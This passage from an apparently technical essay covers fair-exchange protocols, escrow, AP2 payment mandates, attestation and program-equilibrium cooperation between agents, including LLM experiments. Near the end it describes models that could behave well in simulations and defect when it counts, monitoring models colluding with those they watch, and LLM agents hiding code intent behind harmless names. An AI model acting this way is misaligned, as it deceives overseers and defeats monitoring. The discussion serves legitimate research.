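The proof looks at each agent's fallback, the bit it would choose if the other quit now. Before any messages, the fallbacks are independent, so if both are fair they match half the time. By the end they must match more often, so some message must make a match more likely. The agent about to send that message can check its own fallback first. If the fallback is the bit it wants, it sends the message and then quits; otherwise it quits at once. Cleve defines 4r + 1 such ways of quitting and shows that their average effect is at least the bound.

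Cheating this way takes no unusual computing power, and encryption doesn't prevent it. The theorem assumes that the agents have no trusted third party and that the honest agent must choose a bit even if the other quits. It extends to larger groups if half the members may be faulty.

Cleve's bound also applies to exchanging contracts. If A and B could exchange two random bits fairly, neither could see the result of comparing them and then keep it from the other. The comparison would therefore give them a perfectly fair coin flip, which the bound rules out.

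### Releasing signatures a little at a time

Even and Yacobi's argument depends on a message that suddenly completes a signature, so one remedy is to release the signatures gradually. Even and colleagues propose a protocol in which each agent has pairs of secret keys, and an agent is committed once the other knows both keys in any of its pairs. The agents take turns revealing one more bit of every key.

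They also need a way to detect false bits. Before the release begins, each agent receives one key from each of the other's pairs, chosen at random, without the other learning which. To stop B from completing a pair, A would have to falsify at least one key in every pair. B would notice the deception if it already had any of the falsified keys. With 20 pairs, A's chance of escaping detection is about one in a million.

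If B quits right after receiving a set of bits, A has one more bit of a key to guess than B does. Finding the key by trial and error then takes A about twice as long if they have similar computing power. But if B has 1,000 times as much computing power and quits when it needs another hour to find the missing bits, A needs about 2,000 hours, or twelve weeks. Asokan considers equal computing power an unreasonable assumption when an individual deals with a large organisation.

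*A fair protocol for signing contracts* avoids this assumption by having both agents sign a new version of the contract in each round, with a slightly higher probability of being valid. If they end up in a dispute, a judge upholds the contract with roughly the probability they have reached. If the probability rises by one percentage point per round, an agent that quits early gains an advantage of about one point. The protocol takes many messages and needs a judge whose rulings both agents accept.

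### A third party that acts only in disputes

A trusted third party, or trustee, makes the exchange simple. Both agents send it their signatures, and it forwards them once it has both. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that even when messages arrive on time, the exchange problem has no solution without such a party, meaning a specific process that every participant trusts in advance.

In the 1990s, Asokan, Schunter and Waidner developed "optimistic" protocols, in which the agents contact the trustee only if something goes wrong. In a typical version, A and B first exchange promises to sign and then exchange signatures.

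| Message due | What the waiting agent does if it doesn't arrive |
|---|---|
| 1. A's promise | B walks away |
| 2. B's promise | A asks the trustee to cancel |
| 3. A's signature | B asks the trustee to complete the contract |
| 4. B's signature | A asks the trustee to complete the contract |

If B receives A's signature and then stops responding, A shows the trustee B's promise, and the trustee issues either B's signature or a certificate that the contract treats as equivalent. The trustee gives the same answer to every later request about that contract, so if A asks to cancel just as B asks to complete, both get the answer to whichever request arrived first.

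Earlier versions set a time limit for complaints. Asokan points out that with a short limit, an honest agent might complain too late, and with a long one, the other agent might wait a long time to learn the outcome. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner solved this problem with a protocol in which either agent can force a fair ending without the other's cooperation.

The trustee must be honest and keep its records of disputed contracts more or less indefinitely. Every message between an agent and the trustee must eventually arrive. If those messages could be lost for good, the agents would face the generals' problem again, even if everyone were honest. The trustee must also be able either to supply what is missing or to cancel what one side has already received. That is easy to arrange for a signature, but a trustee can't supply a data file it has never seen.

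### Two-phase commit and how it blocks

Agents that belong to one operator may trust each other but still worry about crashes. Databases usually handle this with two-phase commit, in which a coordinator manages the decision:

1. The coordinator asks A and B whether they can switch.
2. An agent that can switch records this permanently and votes yes. From then on, it may not back out by itself.
3. If both vote yes, the coordinator records a decision to switch. Otherwise it records a decision to stay. It then tells both agents.

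The agents never carry out different decisions, provided they follow the rules and their records survive crashes. But if B votes yes and the coordinator crashes before B hears the decision, B can't safely switch, because A may have voted no. B also can't safely stay, because the coordinator may have told A to switch. If A can't tell B the outcome, B has to keep everything ready until the coordinator recovers, which is called blocking.

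Two-phase commit avoids the two generals impossibility result because it doesn't require the agents to act simultaneously or finish by a particular time. It is a poor way to sign a contract with a stranger, because the other agent can vote yes and then refuse to deliver.

### Escrow on a public ledger

Strangers can use a program on a blockchain as their trustee. *OptiSwap* (Eckey, Faust and Schlosser, 2019) uses such a program to settle disputes between a buyer and a seller of digital goods. The program does little when the two agree.

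In a simple escrow with a deadline, B sends A an encrypted file, and A deposits the price with the program. B can collect the money only by publishing the correct decryption key on the ledger, where A can read it, before 2:00. If B doesn't, the program returns the deposit to A.

The deadline creates a risk for B. Suppose B sends the key at 1:59, but the ledger is busy and doesn't record it until 2:01. A can now read the key and also take back its deposit. If an entry can take up to ten minutes to appear, B has to send the key by 1:50. If the delay has no known limit, no deadline is completely safe. A must also check that the program accepts only the right key, and that the key unlocks the file A wants. The program could hold the money for the year's hosting, but it couldn't check by itself whether B was providing a good service.

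### What each agent has to know

A and B's original decision about switching databases shows what enforcement changes. Suppose both have agreed that if one switches and the other stays, the one that stays pays the other 10. Both have put 10 into an escrow that enforces this. Their payoffs become:

| | B switches | B stays |
|---|---|---|
| **A switches** | 1, 1 | 1, −10 |
| **A stays** | −10, 1 | 0, 0 |

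A now gains 1 by switching whatever B does, so it no longer needs to be 90% confident that B will switch. It does need confidence that the escrow will pay. If the escrow pays out with probability q, A's expected payoff from switching while B stays is 10q − 9, so A has no expected loss, whatever B does, if q is at least 0.9. This is the same threshold as before, but it now applies to whether the escrow pays instead of whether B switches.

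The optimistic protocol doesn't require common knowledge either. When B sends the final signature, it doesn't know whether the message will arrive, so the agents don't have common knowledge that both have signed. But B already has A's signature, and A can get a replacement for B's from the trustee. Each agent does need to know that the trustee will follow its rule. A is protected even if B misunderstands the rule, although B may then refuse to sign.

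Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, in *Fair Exchange*, say that the parties can learn how a trustee will behave only through detailed code inspection and secured hardware. The parties usually leave this to experts, so they end up trusting the experts. Asokan's protocols aim to limit the damage from a dishonest trustee by letting the victim prove the misconduct to an outside arbiter.

### Who is bound when the agent is software

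An operator can copy an LLM agent, restart it without its earlier context or give it new instructions. If A promises in a message to buy the hosting, it may not remember the promise after a restart, or may ignore it after getting new instructions. B should therefore want a commitment backed by something that lasts longer than one running copy, such as the company A works for or money in escrow.

A digital signature shows only that someone used a particular key. If two copies of agent A hold the same key, agent B can't tell which copy signed, and each copy may sign a contract without the other knowing. The operator can give each copy its own key, or make all copies consult one record of commitments before signing. A restarted agent also needs such a record, just as a database needs a record of its vote after a crash.

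B also has to know whether A had authority to sign. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in September 2025, deals with this question for purchases. Its records are called mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how an agent can buy something while its user is away:

1. The user approves limits, such as "hosting for one year, at most $10,000", on a screen that ordinary software controls without a language model. The user's key, or that of a trusted agent provider, signs these limits as "open" mandates, which also contain the agent's public key.
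2. The seller signs the exact order.
3. The agent uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for that order, one for the purchase and one for the payment.
4. The seller and the payment companies check the signatures and whether the order is within the limits. Ordinary code must do this, even if a language model handles the rest of their work.
5. The seller and its payment processor return signed receipts that accept or reject the mandates.

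These records give B good evidence that the user authorised this agent to make this kind of purchase. B doesn't need to know anything about A's reasoning. But the records don't show that the user had the right thing in mind or that B will deliver, and they don't settle who pays for a mistake. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the user, the agent's developer, the merchant and the card issuer among those who might be accountable. The protocol is meant only to supply evidence that helps payment networks decide.

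If the receipts get lost, A can't tell whether it has bought the hosting. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it receives a rejection of the previous one. This prevents A from buying twice, but A may have to wait, like an agent in two-phase commit that has voted yes but hasn't received the decision.

Copying can defeat that rule. Suppose two copies of A hold the same key and the same open mandates, and each presents them to a different seller. Neither copy can tell that it is breaking the rule. A payment company that keeps a record of used mandates could refuse the second purchase, but a seller that sees only its own order couldn't detect the problem. New instructions can cause a similar problem. If the user tells A on Tuesday not to buy, Monday's mandates look the same to B as before. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, which limits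 how long the mismatch can last.

The standards are still developing. Version 0.2 of AP2 doesn't cover one shopping agent passing its authority to another. Under UCP, an online commerce standard that works with AP2, mandates apply only if both the business and the agent's platform declare support for them. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that sets standards for secure login, announced work on how agents should prove who they are and act for users. That work draws on AP2 and a proposal from Mastercard.

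### What hardware attestation proves

Hardware attestation lets B check what software A is running, which a mandate doesn't. Some processors contain a secret key that the manufacturer has certified. When a program loads, the processor computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes. B sends a fresh random number, and the processor uses the key to sign the number together with the hash. B then knows that a genuine processor loaded a program with that hash, provided nobody has extracted the key or tampered with the chip.

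The hash covers only what the operator included in it. If it covers the software but not the model's weights or standing instructions, the operator can replace either without B noticing. B also has to know what a program with that hash does. B can find this out by reading the code if the program is a short escrow program. If it is a large language model, B can use a matching hash to confirm that it is the model B tested last week, but not to predict how it will respond to a new message.

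Attestation also can't guarantee that the program will keep running, because the operator can turn the machine off. The operator can also restore a copy of the program's memory from before it made a promise, unless the hardware keeps a counter that can only increase.

Attestation is therefore more useful for a small trustee program than for a whole LLM agent. A and B could each run such a program on secure hardware and have the two programs exchange the signatures. Each program could rely on the other to follow the rules, but their messages would pass through machines that A's and B's operators control. Either operator could cut the connection halfway through the exchange, and the programs might then have to wait for each other, as in two-phase commit.

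## Commitments that depend on reading the other agent's program

Contracts and escrow rely on something outside the two agents to enforce a commitment. If each agent acts through a program that the other can read, an agent can write the commitment into its own program. Agent A's program might contain the rule "cooperate only if B's program will cooperate with me", and B's program can read that rule before deciding what to do.

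### A game between programs

Suppose A and B work for different companies. Each can lend the other spare computing capacity overnight, which costs the lender 1 and is worth 2 to the borrower. If each starts with 1, the payoffs are:

| | B lends | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **A lends** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A keeps** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016). Lending is cooperating and keeping is defecting. Whatever the other agent does, each agent gets 1 more by defecting, so both defect and get 1, although both would get 2 by cooperating. In the database decision, A only needed enough confidence that B would switch, but here A does best to defect even if it is certain that B will cooperate.

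Suppose each company submits a program to decide for it, and each program receives the other's source code as input. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither company could do better by submitting a different one. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named this idea in 2004. His example was a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both companies submit this program, both get 2. If B's company submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), McAfee had described the same program in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

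This program's weakness is that it compares text. Critch points out that the two programs will defect against each other if one copy has an added comment, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. AXRP's *49* (2026), a podcast interview with the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld, adds the example of a program written as "if the two programs are different, defect, else cooperate", which means the same thing but fails the comparison. The companies would have to agree on the exact text beforehand.

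Looser comparisons are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. He thinks the winning program contained those words and defected anyway.

### Cooperating when there is a proof

A's program could instead run B's program and copy its output. But if B's program does the same, they run each other forever.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, avoid the loop with a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it and otherwise defects. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard formal system for whole numbers that can describe programs by coding them as numbers. As long as the system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. FairBot doesn't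 need the other program to be written in any particular way.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. This is less obvious, because each seems to be waiting for a proof about the other, so one might expect both searches to fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and none of them got it right at first.

The reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It states that if a formal system can prove "if p is provable, then p is true", it can also prove p. For example, if arithmetic could prove "if 1 + 1 = 3 is provable, then 1 + 1 = 3", it could also prove that 1 + 1 = 3. This is surprising because "if p is provable, then p is true" sounds harmless for any p.

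Let a be the statement that A's FairBot cooperates with B's, and b the statement that B's cooperates with A's. Barasz and colleagues' proof then goes as follows:

1. B's program cooperates if there is a proof of a. So if a is provable, b is true.
2. Likewise, if b is provable, a is true.
3. If "a and b" is provable, then a is provable and b is provable.
4. So if "a and b" is provable, a and b are both true.
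5. The first four steps use only the text of the programs and elementary logic, so the formal system can itself prove step 4.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove "a and b".
7. Both programs find the proof they are looking for, and both cooperate.

Löb's theorem, used in step 6, has a short proof. Let p be "a and b", and let s be a sentence equivalent to "if s is provable, then p", which formal systems of this kind can construct. Suppose s is provable. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that s is provable. Combining this with s gives a proof of p, so p is true by step 4. This shows that if s is provable, then p is true. That statement is equivalent to s, so the argument proves s. Since s is provable, p follows.

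FairBot has to look for a proof that the other program will cooperate. If a program instead cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect, two copies of it defect against each other, even though the rule sounds more trusting. The derivation is the same as for two FairBots, with cooperation and defection exchanged.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that would have cooperated anyway, so it gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore propose PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate.

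### Proofs of limited length

A real program has to stop searching for proofs at some point. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that consider only proofs of up to k characters, and showed that two such FairBots cooperate if k is large enough. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, note that a program limited to proofs of 10 characters can't even prove that an always-defecting program will defect, whereas a billion characters is more than enough.

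The bounded theorem requires a proof system that can describe any computable function, allows abbreviations, and writes numbers compactly, so that a limit of a billion takes about 30 binary digits rather than a billion strokes. When the system proves that a given proof exists, the new proof also mustn't be too much longer than the original, because everything has to fit within the limit. The two programs can have different limits and different code, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a suitable proof and allows a longer search when its opponent's code is longer.

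Critch argued that the last requirement was reasonable for real theorem provers but didn't prove it. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues proved that a specific system meets a version of it, and they checked the whole theory by computer. AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines of code.

The same work shows that when a length-limited FairBot meets the more trusting program with the same limit, FairBot defects and the trusting program cooperates. The two programs are identical except that "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped. Making the same swap throughout any proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects, so it must be the one that defects. The trusting program gets 0 even though it has its opponent's complete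 code, because it finds no proof of the defection within its limit.

The search is still impractical. Duclaux and colleagues prove that a large enough k exists but don't calculate it, and they work out what the programs do by reasoning about them instead of running them. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^170 strings of just 100 characters to check. Critch and colleagues expect programs could do much better by first trying the statements that would close the loop, as step 4 does.

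### Simulating the other program

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) fixes the simpler approach of running the other program. With a small probability e, the paper's program cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move.

Suppose A and B both use this program with e = 0.05. A's program has a 95% chance of simulating B's. The simulated B has a 95% chance of simulating A's program in turn, and so on. Each program in the chain has a 5% chance of ending it, so the chance of a very long chain is small:

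| Number of simulations | Chance that A's program needs at least this many |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 50 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 0.6% |
| 200 | 0.0035% |

The expected number of simulations is 0.95/0.05 = 19, or 20 runs including A's own. B's program starts its own chain, so the expected total is 38 simulations. Each chain ends with probability 1. The last program in it cooperates outright, the program that simulated it copies that move, and so on back to the start, so A and B both cooperate every time.

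B's company can't gain by submitting something else. Suppose its program defects against A's with probability d. A's program then cooperates with probability 1 − 0.95d, and B's expected payoff is

d + 2(1 − 0.95d) = 2 − 0.9d,

which is highest when d is zero. A program that always defected would get 1.1 on average instead of 2.

For other values of e, B's payoff is 2 − (1 − 2e)d, so the method works with these payoffs whenever e is below a half. A larger e requires less computation. With e = 0.4, the expected number of simulations falls to 1.5, but B then loses only 0.2 by always defecting, and A's program would give its capacity away 40% of the time to an opponent that never cooperates.

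With three agents, a direct extension may never finish running. If each program cooperates outright with probability e = 0.05 and otherwise simulates both of the others, each run leads to 1.9 further runs on average, so there would be about 600 at the tenth level. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by choosing a random simulation depth at the start and giving every simulated program a smaller depth. If all the programs can read the same sequence of random numbers, they can then sustain any outcome that each player strictly prefers to the worst the others could force on it. Without shared random numbers, they can't sustain some of those outcomes.

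### Whether visible code replaces common knowledge

With either method, A's program finds one proof or runs one chain of simulations and then acts, so it doesn't need to work through levels of belief about belief. This might suggest that agents who can read each other's code don't need common knowledge at all.

Agent A's proof is about what agent B's program does when it receives A's program as input. A can rely on the proof only if A has the program that B is really running and B's program receives A's. Hardware attestation may help to establish the first condition.

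Suppose the agents send each other their programs over a network that loses 1% of messages, and an agent that receives nothing defects. In about 2% of cases, exactly one program arrives. The agent that receives it proves that the other would cooperate, so it cooperates. The other agent has nothing to read, so it defects. Acknowledgements can't eliminate this risk, for the same reason that they couldn't help the two generals. FairBots would still average 1.99 each, so the risk hardly matters here, but it would matter if cooperating alone were disastrous.

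Suppose instead that both programs are certain to arrive by noon, and both agents can read the same clock. At noon each agent has the other's program and knows that the other agent has received its program. This is true whenever the exchange takes place, so by the induction rule the exchange is common knowledge, and so is everything it implies, including that both will cooperate. If the arrival times are uncertain, the agents have event-based common knowledge instead, each at the moment its program starts with access to the other's code.

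Making code visible is therefore a way to get common knowledge, but only when the exchange of code is reliable. This condition is easy to miss because the theory makes the exchange part of the rules of the game, which hold in every possible run. Duclaux and colleagues also assume that the set of programs available to the players is common knowledge. Under Halpern and Moses's definition, an agent that has the other's code already knows everything the code implies. An agent with limited computing power uses a proof or simulation to work out those implications.

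Visible code removes the need to trust the other agent's intentions. In the database decision, if the exchange is reliable, A can adopt the rule "switch only if I can prove that B will switch", which gives it 1 or 0, never −9. Staying always gives 0, so A does at least as well with this rule as by staying, whatever it expects B to do.

Even when the programs can read each other's code, the companies may still need to coordinate on which programs to submit, because many pairs of programs are equilibria. Two programs that always defect are an equilibrium. So are many unequal arrangements, as Oesterheld explains in the AXRP interview. For example, A might always lend while B lends 60% of the time, with both programs defecting if either company submits anything else. A would get 1.2 and B would get 2.4, and both are more than the 1 each would get if both defected.

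### What an LLM agent can read in another

The identical-program method works because the shared program text contains the rule "cooperate with identical programs". Two copies of a language model could confirm that they are identical and still both defect, because their weights need not encode that rule.

No one can read a model's weights as a rule of conduct either, because they are billions of numbers with no line that specifies when the model will cooperate. Cooper and colleagues warn that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld doubts that one could prove things about many practical programs. He regards the proof-based results partly as a metaphor for agents that have good but informal reasons to predict each other. Whether Löb's theorem has a counterpart for such reasons is an open question.

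Simulation is more promising because A can run B's model without understanding it. But A would need B's full context and either its weights or at least access to the model. B's company may not want to share a prompt that contains the highest price it would pay. B also mustn't be able to tell a simulation from the real decision. If it can, it may cooperate in every simulation and then defect in the real decision.

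Duclaux and colleagues prove that being able to read each other's code doesn't change the possible pure-strategy outcomes if each player can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action the player likes. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players therefore defect. Testing a model on sample inputs allows such a swap if the model can tell the real decision from the tests.

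They also ran simulations to see how much partial information helps. Eight simple programs, including FairBot, played a prisoner's dilemma with slightly different payoffs. Each program received a signal about which opponent it faced, based on how similarly the programs behaved. It cooperated only if it was confident enough that the opponent was one it would cooperate with. The table shows how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity the signal had to remove before full cooperation became an equilibrium.

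| Confidence required to cooperate | Uncertainty the signal must remove |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14% |
| 80% | 48% |
| 100% | 100% |

When programs required 80% confidence, every equilibrium was mutual defection if the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty, but every simulated population ended up cooperating if it removed 48%. The exact numbers depend on the eight programs chosen, so they can't be applied to LLM agents. The result still suggests that agents can benefit from an incomplete view of each other, provided it reveals something about what they will do.

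Cooperation between models isn't always good for the people who deploy them. If one model is supposed to report another's misconduct, cooperation between the two is collusion. Duclaux and colleagues therefore suggest that designers should control how much such models can learn about each other.

### Experiments in which language models write the programs

Language models can avoid the problem of unreadable weights by writing a short program to choose their actions. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well this works.

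The first experiment tested whether models can predict behaviour from code. Each model read 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and judged whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Some versions replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings.

| Model | Correct, original code | Correct, names scrambled |
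|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), reasoning step by step | 75.1% | 65.6% |

Scrambling the names in the code made little difference to the better models, so they were clearly following its logic. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. Current models are stronger than these, but even a model that reads code well makes mistakes that a valid proof would rule out. An agent that was right 88% of the time about whether its partner would switch databases would fall just short of the 90% that A and B need.

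In the main experiment, two agents based on the model Kimi K2 each wrote a program to play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against the other's program. During play, each program could read the opponent's current code. The agents then saw each other's code and the results, and wrote new programs, for ten cycles in all. The researchers repeated this ten times for each pairing of three kinds of agent, prompted to maximise their score, to do so cooperatively, or to use deception where it helped.

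The programs used the opponent's code most in the first cycle and much less after that. The agents soon found that simple rules based on the opponent's past moves, such as copying its last one, worked nearly as well and were hard to exploit. Between cycles, the agents still revised their programs in response to the opponent's code. From the second cycle on, another language model, acting as judge, classified only 9.9% of their changes as unrelated to the opponent's previous program.

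Agents told to deceive tried to mislead their readers. In a second game, about collecting coins on a grid, one of them planned to use harmless-looking function names to hide a routine that predicted its opponent's next move. Such agents didn't do much better than their opponents overall. But the attempt shows a risk in relying on a model's impression of code, because names could mislead the model but wouldn't affect a proof or a simulation.

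A smaller experiment came closer to Tennenholtz's original idea. Two instances of DeepSeek-V3 each wrote a program meant to cooperate with similar programs, without agreeing on any text. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. But the prompt also suggested cooperating at first and copying the opponent's last move when in doubt, which could produce most of this cooperation even if the programs never compared code.

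The same doubt applies to the main experiment, because agents in a repeated game can reward and punish each other's past moves, and so can cooperate without seeing each other's code. A clearer test would have the models write programs for a single-round game and compare how often the programs cooperate when they can read each other's code and when they can't.
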